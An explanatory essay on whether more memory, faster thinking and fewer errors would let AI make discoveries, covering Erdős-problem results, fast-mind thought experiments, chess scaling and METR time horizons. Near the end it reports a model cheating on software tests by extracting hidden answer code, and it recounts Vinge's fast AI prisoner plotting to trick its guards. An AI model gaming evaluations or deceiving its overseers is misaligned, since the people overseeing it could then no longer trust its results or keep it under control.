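Language models seem to provide a test of a larger memory that people cannot, because they have absorbed text from nearly every academic field. In a 2023 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Dwarkesh Patel asked why the models had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure, which is very close to what Swanson did.

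One possible answer is that the models had stored the facts in a form that was hard to use. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the celebrity, its accuracy fell to 33%. A model is less likely to connect a fact with others if it can recall that fact in only one direction. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen suggested instead that a language model computes only in response to a request, whereas a person's mind wanders. Gwern proposed a program that would repeatedly pick random pairs of ideas, ask a model to look for a connection, and have a second model discard the dull ones.

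In a well-known mistake, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had instead done a useful literature search. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts that it found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had not seen.

A much better example came in May 2026. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine, the solution used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques had helped solve other important problems. Improve the News' *OpenAI Reportedly Cracks 80-Year-Old Math Conjecture* (2026) describes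 a connection between algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary number system, and discrete geometry, which studies arrangements of points and shapes. Patel had said that this kind of link between fields was missing.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results, this time from GPT-6 Astra, with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, so those two results could be correct but less original than they first appeared.

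### Sixty-eight problems and 722 manuscripts

Announcements like these leave out how often a model failed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) measured this in *FrontierMath Erdős* by giving five models the same 68 unsolved problems. Bloom chose problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person had found them. The models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the benchmark separately from a larger, less systematic set of attempts with Astra.

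| | Benchmark run | All attempts with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | One attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours | Larger budgets, varied set-ups and repeated attempts |
| Problems solved | Astra 2, the other four models 0 | 5 |
| Cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |

One of the five additional or original solutions settled what was probably Erdős's oldest open problem, from 1931. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that with n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for large enough sets, the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

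These scores may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model could find a correct argument but use up its budget while translating it into Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Still, Astra failed on most of the problems even with repeated attempts.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem concerning which puzzles are hard to solve even approximately. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports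 that most results followed one fixed procedure, averaging about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions included a result on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry.

Only some of this work has passed a formal check. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times says the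 group had not endorsed them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people should treat the claim that a single agent solved these problems in one go as unverified until others can use the model.

Later evidence suggests that a good part of the release is sound. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved by humans or AI, and OpenAI's release accounted for many of them. Bloom had picked the 68 problems for their difficulty only two months earlier. The count is not a benchmark score, though, because OpenAI chose its own budget and methods.

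Patel's objection no longer holds in mathematics as he stated it in 2023, but part of it survives, because in all these cases somebody had already asked the question. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, which is the harder part of much research. Swanson, by contrast, noticed a question that nobody had asked. AI has achieved less in medicine, which was Patel's own example. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that its AI system Robin had proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. The drug did well in tests on cells, which are much weaker evidence than a trial with patients.

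### Was it memory or reasoning?

In 2023, when Patel raised his objection, models already held far more facts than any person. The discoveries came three years later, after developers had greatly improved the models' ability to reason at length. This suggests that a large memory is not enough to make discoveries, as does the evidence from S. and Kim Peek.

The Erdős benchmark supports the same conclusion. All five models had the same offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and all had presumably learned a great deal of mathematics in training, but only Astra solved any of the problems. On a different set of open problems, access to this library had made no difference to accuracy. One of the two problems Astra solved in the benchmark run, a problem about networks, took it 15 hours, although its solution needed no advanced theory.

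Memory may still have been important. However well it reasoned, a model that knew no algebraic number theory would have had to reinvent the subject to reach the unit distance result. The effects of memory and reasoning may multiply, so that doubling either does little if the other is close to zero. The models also differ in size, training and the time they spend on a problem, so we can't tell from comparing them how much memory and reasoning each contributed.

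It is often hard to tell how much of a solution came from memory. In September 2026, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, which would settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the claim raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Even when nobody disputes the credit, Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that experts may need a long time to decide which parts are new.

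A controlled experiment could separate the effect of memory from that of reasoning. A developer could train two copies of a model in the same way, but remove every text on algebraic number theory from one copy's training data. Both would then attempt the unit distance problem with the same budget. If only the fully trained copy succeeded, its extra knowledge would explain the result. The developer could then give the other copy a textbook on the subject and see whether and how quickly it caught up.

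## What would faster thinking make possible?

Two copies of a model could know the same things but run at different speeds. If one ran a thousand times faster, it could do a year of the other's thinking in under nine hours. People disagree about what a mind would achieve with that extra time, partly because they picture very different minds.

### A fast dog and a fast Einstein

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, distinguished two ways of being smarter than people. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in a way that speed doesn't explain.

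Vinge thought that even the weak kind would be hard to control. He imagined a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly. A year would pass for the prisoner every 32 seconds, so the prisoner could spend several years working out how to trick the guards during a short conversation. But he thought the strong kind would be profoundly different. He doubted, for example, that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of "doggy living".

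Real dogs seem to support him. There are probably more than 500 million of them, so together they live about a thousand years every minute, and none has ever come up with a theorem. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those years are spread across separate dogs that can pass on very little of what they learn, while Vinge's fast dog could build on a thousand years of its own experience. Still, few people would expect the fast dog to discover much beyond better ways to find food.

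In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Scott Aaronson (2022) described an AI that would say whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but think a thousand times faster. If it started with the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year, it could do as much thinking as Einstein would have done in a thousand years at his best. Aaronson added equally fast versions of the mathematician John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, who could all talk to thousands of copies of themselves. He thought these minds would soon do most of the world's important intellectual work.

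Aaronson didn't expect anyone to build AI this way. He chose Einstein as his example because Einstein's brain had existed. If thinking is computation, a computer could in principle do the same thinking faster. Since such an AI would clearly count as a "superintelligence", Aaronson concluded that whether people can build one is a question of engineering, not philosophy.

Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant at everything. Einstein resisted quantum mechanics, and in the early 1950s he said that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Pinker doubted that anyone would call a machine superintelligent for giving such advice in seconds instead of years. But every expert has limits like these, and a machine that found general relativity in four days would be extraordinary even if its politics were naive.

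A comment by the computer scientist Ernest Davis is harder to answer. He imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and evolution. Davis expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthrough, although the scientist's IQ might have been as high as Einstein's. He accepted that a sped-up Einstein would have produced the great papers of 1905 within a day, but doubted that anyone could confidently predict what would come after general relativity. Aaronson allowed that a thousand years might not have added much to Einstein's achievements, but considered this a radical view that needs an argument.

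Someone who accepts the threshold view would expect the results for both the dog and Einstein. Together they suggest that speed can't supply an ability that a mind lacks but is very valuable to a mind that has it. Davis's scientist is harder for that view to explain, because he is on Einstein's side of the threshold, yet speed doesn't seem to help him much. A defender could say that stubbornness, which is a bias, held him back and that a thousand years of failed predictions might have worn it down, but nobody knows whether they would have. Aaronson's 2008 argument that ordinary people could follow a much faster mind in slow motion doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns what people could understand and not what the fast mind would discover.

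### Searches that grow too quickly

DragonGod had a more general reason to doubt the value of speed. Much useful thinking seems to be a search for something, such as a plan, a proof or a short explanation of some data, and the number of possibilities often multiplies with every step.

Suppose each step offers b options. Looking d steps ahead then means checking b^d possibilities. A mind that works s times faster can check s × b^d of them in the same time, which lets it look this many steps ahead:

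d + log s / log b

In chess, b is about 35, so a thousandfold speed-up adds log 1000 / log 35, or about 1.9 half-moves (a half-move is one player's move). The fast player could see about one more move by each side.

DragonGod also expected many useful problems to be NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. A well-known example is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Someone who can check every route through 20 cities by a deadline would manage only 22 if they worked a thousand times faster.

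Pinker used the same argument against the fast Einstein, saying that a thousandfold speed-up would be a "rounding error" in a search through all possible scientific theories. One commenter replied that it would make the search a thousand times faster. They are both right, but about different problems. The speed-up would shorten a search from a century to five weeks, but a search that would have taken a trillion years would still take a billion. So the value of speed depends on how many important problems people can't solve now but could solve with a thousand times as long.

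Aaronson had a different reply to Pinker. He argued that Einstein had a talent for finding shortcuts rather than searching through every possible theory, and that a fast Einstein would have the same talent. In the formula, a good thinker has a small b and gains more from speed.

| How the player searches | Options per half-move | Half-moves added by a thousandfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Considers every legal move | 35 | 1.9 |
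| Stops examining a move after finding one good reply to it, and always tries the best moves first | about 6 | 3.9 |
| Recognises three moves worth considering | 3 | 6.3 |
| Searches like the chess program Stockfish 17 | about 1.7 | 13 |

The last row uses measurements from *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project. When Stockfish 17 searched 30 half-moves deep from the starting position, it examined about 6.3 million positions, roughly as many as a full search would if each half-move had only 1.7 options. The 1.7 figure may still understate the value of speed, since searching to depth 30 took only ten times as many positions as searching to depth 20. However, Stockfish drops most lines before the stated depth and extends a few beyond it, so it could miss something that a full search would find.

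### Hard in theory, easier in practice

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen makes a broader case against the argument from hard problems by breaking it into four premises: most important tasks belong to difficult classes of problems, even the best mind can solve only slightly larger cases of them, solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards, and slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run. The argument fails if any of these is false, and Gwern thinks all of them are false or doubtful.

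The first premise is flawed. A problem is NP-hard because of its worst cases, but the cases people care about are often much easier. For example, researchers have found the shortest possible route through one set of 85,900 cities. They also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one, which is close enough for a delivery company.

Another option is to change the problem. A warehouse robot may be bad at finding its way by sight, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor. In codebreaking, trying every key is the kind of search DragonGod had in mind, because each extra binary digit in the key doubles the work. A thousandfold speed-up makes up for only ten extra digits, so designers can easily keep ahead of faster computers. But Gwern points out that the US National Security Agency often gets around encryption by other means,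 such as stealing keys or tampering with computers during shipping.

These examples show that speed can be useful even when a problem's worst cases are very hard, but they don't show that discovering a new theory is one of the easier cases. People have known good methods for planning routes for decades, while nobody has a general method for inventing something like general relativity.

### What computing power buys in chess

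Chess provides much better data on the value of speed, because researchers can give the same program more time and count how many more games it wins. They measure strength with Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means a score of about ten to one.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 points per doubling. For Go, the same increase was associated with a gain of 246 points. Programmers were also improving their methods over this period, so some of these gains may have come from better software.

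A test reported in *Doubling of time control*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, avoids this problem. It used one program, Komodo 9.3, on one processor and doubled its thinking time eight times. After each doubling, the program played 3,000 games against a copy of itself with half as much time.

| Thinking time | Elo gain from the last doubling | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 144 | 144 |
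| 4 times | 133 | 277 |
| 8 times | 112 | 389 |
| 16 times | 101 | 490 |
| 32 times | 93 | 583 |
| 64 times | 73 | 656 |
| 128 times | 59 | 715 |
| 256 times | 51 | 766 |

The gains from doubling the time shrink. The version with more time has an expected score of about 70% against its opponent after the first doubling, but only about 57% after the eighth.

Draws explain part of this. They become more common as both sides play better, and they pull the score towards 50%. Suppose a player wins three games for every one it loses. With no draws, it scores 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points. If 60% of games are draws, it scores only 60%, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reported that with another program, Gaviota, the gains shrank much less when he left draws out.

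*Useful data* describes a 1,000-game match between two copies of Stockfish, one of which had eight times as long to think, as if it were thinking eight times faster. That copy won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5. The draws kept its lead to 218 Elo points, which sounds modest for a player that almost never lost.

Kai Laskos, who had called the Komodo results the new reference on the subject, was more cautious by 2020. He wrote in *Doubling of time control* that the gain from doubling also depends on the openings and the opponents, and that he would no longer talk about it in general terms. Blass (2026) claimed in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that the best chess programs now gain almost nothing from doubled speed. This was a forum remark, not a measurement, but it is plausible. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a program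 close to perfection has little left to gain. Blass expected larger gains in a similar game with no draws or a bigger board. If that is right, the gains are shrinking mainly because chess has a ceiling, and they are poor evidence about research, where nobody knows of any such ceiling.

The same programs also show that better methods can make up for less speed. Stockfish 14 needs about 16 times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in the longer of the two kinds of game the project tested. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a modern version of Stockfish on an ordinary PC from 1994 can match Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. This supports Pinker's claim that the quality of a search matters as well as its speed. But a worse program can also make up for its weaker methods by thinking longer, which Vinge's dog presumably can't do.

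### When a small lead is enough

Thompson and colleagues conclude that steady improvement requires exponential growth in computing power. They found the same pattern in weather forecasting, where ten times the computing power makes temperature forecasts three days ahead about a third of a degree more accurate. This seems to support DragonGod's view.

In a contest, though, steady gains in rating multiply a player's advantage. A player with a lead of 242 Elo points scores about four points for every one the opponent scores. If each tenfold increase in speed were worth 242 points, a thousandfold increase would be worth 726, and the faster player would score about 65 points for every one the opponent scored.

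Gwern adds that small advantages accumulate. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2882, and in 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3358. At those ratings, Komodo would score about 94% on average against Carlsen. Gwern treats this as a 94% chance of winning each game and calculates that Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. The calculation ignores draws, but a competitor who is slightly better at each step may still be almost certain to win if there are enough steps.

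This is a good reply to the premise that slightly better solutions bring only slightly greater rewards, as long as there is an opponent. An inventor who gets to the patent office a day before a rival may get the whole market. But researchers looking for a cure for cancer are not racing against nature, and a forecast that is a third of a degree more accurate is only slightly more useful. DragonGod's argument therefore works better for problems that people want to solve than for rivals they want to defeat.

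### Are faster people smarter?

Psychologists have compared people's mental speed with their intelligence for more than fifty years. They usually measure speed with very easy tasks, such as pressing a button when a light comes on or deciding which of two lines is longer. Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon (2008) reviewed 172 studies with more than 53,000 participants. People with higher intelligence scores tended to be faster, but the average correlation was only 0.24, so the two measures shared about 6% of their variation.

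As with working memory, correlations between single tests probably underestimate the link between the underlying abilities. In a second exchange with Aaronson, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker describes general intelligence in people as a rough measure of how efficiently the brain processes information, including how fast nerves carry signals. But he doesn't think we can learn about superintelligence by extending that measure upwards. He points out that in the 1970s a few lines of code could already beat everyone at recalling digits.

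In *Faster, but not smarter*, Anna-Lena Schubert and colleagues (2018) tested whether faster processing causes higher intelligence test scores. They gave people nicotine, which speeds up simple reactions. The participants processed information faster, but their scores did not improve. One possible explanation is that some other feature of the brain makes people both quicker and better at reasoning.

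This is useful evidence against the idea that small differences in speed explain why some people reason better than others, but it is much weaker evidence about large speed-ups. Nicotine has only a small effect on speed, and the benefit of a small speed-up might be too small to notice. For Stockfish, *Useful data* estimates that a 1% speed-up is worth about 1.4 Elo points in longer games. Nobody could detect that in a few dozen games, but a thousandfold speed-up would give the same program an overwhelming advantage.

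Researchers can't make a person think ten times faster, but they can give someone ten times as long, which should have much the same effect apart from tiredness and boredom. In November 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a comparison of human experts and AI systems on the same AI research tasks under several time limits. With two hours, the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the AI. Those systems are now very old, so we can't infer from the result which side would win today. But it shows that a quick mind can do better on a short deadline and worse on a long one, because it makes less progress with each extra hour.

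### Giving AI models longer to reason

Developers can now control how long a language model reasons before it answers. Varying this is the closest thing to an experiment on the value of speed, because a model that runs ten times faster can write ten times as many reasoning steps in the same time.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) tried a simple version in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*. Whenever their model was about to finish its reasoning, they kept it from stopping and added the word "Wait". The model then continued and sometimes found a mistake. This raised its score on a difficult 30-problem mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two problems. The score stopped rising after they had added the word six times, and making the model continue too often could leave it repeating itself.

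More time can even make the answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to expose cases where models do worse the longer they reason. One task tells the model that someone has an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant probability that the apple is of a certain variety, and asks how many fruits the person has. With longer reasoning, some models were more likely to get distracted by the probability and answer wrongly. Because the tasks were designed to expose such failures, the results don't show how common they are in ordinary use.

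The effect of extra reasoning also varied in the 2026 results described earlier. More reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score in the ARC-AGI-3 games considerably with the standard harness, but made almost no difference with the harness that kept better track of the model's earlier work. The extra reasoning had apparently helped mostly by making up for poor memory.

The mathematics results are closer to Vinge's dog. All five models in the Erdős benchmark had the same limits on time and cost, but only Astra solved anything. One of its solutions took 15 hours, so a much shorter limit would probably have prevented it. The other four models may only have needed more time, or they might have kept failing for years.

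The evidence supports a moderate version of Vinge's doubt. Extra time soon stops helping a model unless it can detect its own mistakes and try a new approach.

### Waiting for the world

Even a mind that made perfect use of its time would often have to wait for experiments. Pinker's other objection to the fast Einstein was that science depends on them, and clinical trials and particle accelerators don't run any faster when scientists think faster. He concluded that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by as much.

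A rule from computing called Amdahl's law gives the size of this effect. If a share p of a project can go s times faster and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole project goes this many times faster:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are experiments. A mind a thousand times faster finishes the thinking in about 15 hours, but the experiments still take 10 weeks, so the whole project is only about ten times faster. A mind a million times faster would save less than one more day.

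| Share of the project that is thinking | Effect of a thousandfold speed-up on the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times faster |
| 90% | 9.9 times faster |
| 99% | 91 times faster |
| 99.9% | 500 times faster |

However, the law's limit holds only if the fast mind does the project in the same way as a slow one. People often run an experiment because it is easier than thinking for another year. For a fast mind, experiments take much longer than thinking, so it would plan them more carefully. Suppose it did ten times as much thinking and therefore needed only half as many experiments. The thinking would take about six days and the experiments five weeks, so the whole project would be about 17 times faster instead of ten.

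Faster thinking could also get more out of data people already have. Mateus Araújo, a commenter on Aaronson's debate with Pinker, argued that physicists already had the theoretical basis for special relativity in 1862, so a fast enough mind might have found it 43 years before Einstein did. Araújo thought such a mind might also have reached general relativity in 1862, because the mathematics that theory required did not depend on experiments.

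Faster thinking would speed up some tests of a theory but not others, as general relativity shows. The theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859, so Einstein could check that part at his desk. But it also predicted how much the Sun bends starlight, and astronomers only confirmed this during an eclipse in 1919, more than three years after he had finished the theory. To a mind a thousand times faster, that would have felt like more than three thousand years. In medicine the wait is often harder to avoid. For example, doctors have to wait five years to find out whether a drug helps patients live five years longer.

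Programming is at the other extreme, since a programmer can test most changes within minutes. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, described how AI had ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different programming language or type of computer. The AI averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day. A programmer who ported 500 lines every working day would have needed more than four years.

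This is an impressive example of what speed can do, but it is close to the best case. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, so nobody has to discover anything or wait for an experiment. Several copies of an AI can also work on different parts of a program at once, so we can't tell from the total how fast any one copy was. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it sells AI for programming and had bought Bun in December 2025.

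### Could a fast mind keep getting faster?

A fast AI might use its speed to design a faster AI, which could then design an even faster one. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this could go on for long, and in *Against the singularity hypothesis* he argues against the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more capable than people.

One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. After adjusting for inflation, every billion dollars of drug research in the United States led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He also says that a process can go no faster than its bottlenecks allow, which is the point of Amdahl's law. New AI hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which thinking faster doesn't build.

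A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an AI improves itself in rounds, and each round doubles its speed.

- If each round takes twice as much thinking as the one before, every round lasts equally long, and the AI's speed grows at a steady rate.
- If each round takes three times as much thinking, every round lasts half as long again as the one before, and growth slows down.
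- If each round takes only one and a half times as much thinking, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates.

Growth can therefore accelerate even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the AI's speed increases faster than the difficulty does. But if every round also includes a month of making new chips, no round can be shorter than a month, and growth can't keep accelerating no matter how easy the thinking is.

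Thorstad supports his case with the history of computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind this fell eighteenfold. This is good evidence that ideas became harder to find. It also shows that progress can stay steady for decades if research effort grows fast enough, and adding many fast AI researchers is one way that effort might grow.

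He also cites findings by Thompson and colleagues to argue that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The weather figures support him better than the chess and Go figures do, because each equal gain in Elo rating multiplies a player's advantage over a fixed opponent. There is no agreed scale for measuring how much more intelligent a player has become.

Thorstad makes a strong case against assuming that growth will accelerate for long, but he doesn't try to show that AI will stay close to human speed. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Growth could also slow well before any physical limit and still leave AI thinking many times faster than people.

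## What would fewer errors and less bias make possible?

Extra speed does little for a mind that makes a mistake early on and builds everything else on it. The commenter who replied to DragonGod listed freedom from biases as an advantage alongside speed and memory, but many mistakes are random slips rather than biases. If a bathroom scale's readings vary randomly by up to a kilogram either way, the average of many readings will be close to your true weight, but averaging won't correct a scale that always reads two kilograms too high.

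### Why small gains in accuracy matter

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length of task that succeeds half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
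|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | practically zero |
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

Once errors are rare, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of the tasks a mind can complete. A mind that gets 99.9% of steps right can complete tasks ten times as long as one that gets 99% right, although a test of single steps would show a difference of less than one percentage point.

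Multiplying two 50-digit numbers on paper takes about 5,000 steps. A clerk who gets 99.9% of steps right has less than a 1% chance of getting the correct answer. To succeed half the time, the clerk would have to average no more than one error in about 7,200 steps. So two people who know the same method and have the same paper can differ enormously in how often they get the right answer, just because one is more careful.

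### How repairing mistakes changes this

Suppose the clerk divides the 5,000 steps into 50 sections of 100, has a reliable way to check each section, and repeats any that are wrong. Each attempt at a section is right about 90% of the time, so the whole job takes the work of about 55 sections on average. Without these checks, the clerk would need about 149 attempts at the entire multiplication to get one right.

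If there is no reliable check, the clerk can do each step three times and take the majority answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of error, at least two of the three go wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The clerk can then complete about 2,300 steps half the time, up from 69, but has to do three times the work. This corrects only slips, because a clerk who learned that 7 × 8 is 54 will write 54 all three times.

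In the 1950s, John von Neumann showed that a machine built from unreliable parts can calculate reliably for as long as its designer wants, provided that each part fails rarely enough and there are enough spares. This is a real threshold, and a mind could cross it just by gradually becoming more accurate. Deutsch considers error correction essential for any jump to universality because, without it, small errors build up and limit how far a process can go. People who check their work seem to have crossed this threshold already. A more accurate mind would still need fewer checks, and its advantage would be larger on tasks where nobody can tell whether a step was right.

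### Long tasks in language models

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models carry out a simple plan they are given. The models received a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn they saw a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, answering without written reasoning, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

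A constant accuracy of 99% would have allowed 69 turns. The models did worse partly because they became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the model made next. Larger models handled long histories better but still showed this effect.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. They could also do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the simple formula applied, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini one in 540. These models are old now. A model can also add numbers in groups, so the figures don't show how many steps it took in sequence.

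Combining several attempts by majority vote helped only slightly. One likely reason is that the models tended to repeat their mistakes, as the clerk does with 7 × 8.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested a simple explanation of METR's results, that an agent is equally likely to fail during each minute of work the task would take a person. The 50% horizon is then like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

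On this model, the 80% horizon should be 0.322 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) times the 50% horizon. METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which is fairly close.

A constant failure rate is a poor match for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's results on METR's older set of tasks. The 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so the 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. Noise could explain part of the mismatch, since METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and the bottom of that range would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. But other recent models show a similar pattern, with success falling more slowly on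 long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict.

By 2026, Ord had concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord had mentioned another explanation in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its failure rate stays constant during each task, but its overall 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is only about 43 minutes. Most of the short tasks it fails are from the harder half, and nearly all the long tasks it completes are from the easier half.

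Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that we can't use a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's to tell these explanations apart, however precisely METR measures it, because the curve fits a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Running an agent several times on each task helps show whether an agent that succeeds on half the tasks of a certain length has an even chance on each or always solves the same half. Zhao cites a finding that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Much of the failure on long tasks therefore seems to come from particular tasks that a model can't do, rather than from random slips.

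Zhao's own analysis of the older tasks gives some evidence against a falling failure rate in five leading models, but it relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. On METR's newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

People's success also falls more slowly than the simple model predicts. Ord points out that they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed only about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better than AI agents at repairing mistakes, or the average may combine people of different abilities.

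### METR's latest horizons

The first four figures in the table below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last two come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
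| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | between 11.3 and more than 270 hours |

METR warns against taking the recent figures literally. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that for the long tasks, METR more often had to guess how long people would take. The range for GPT-5.6 Sol is so wide because the model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR considers none of the values for that model reliable.

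Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, partly because the models see poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes. Even within software, a tenfold increase in horizon may be harder at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

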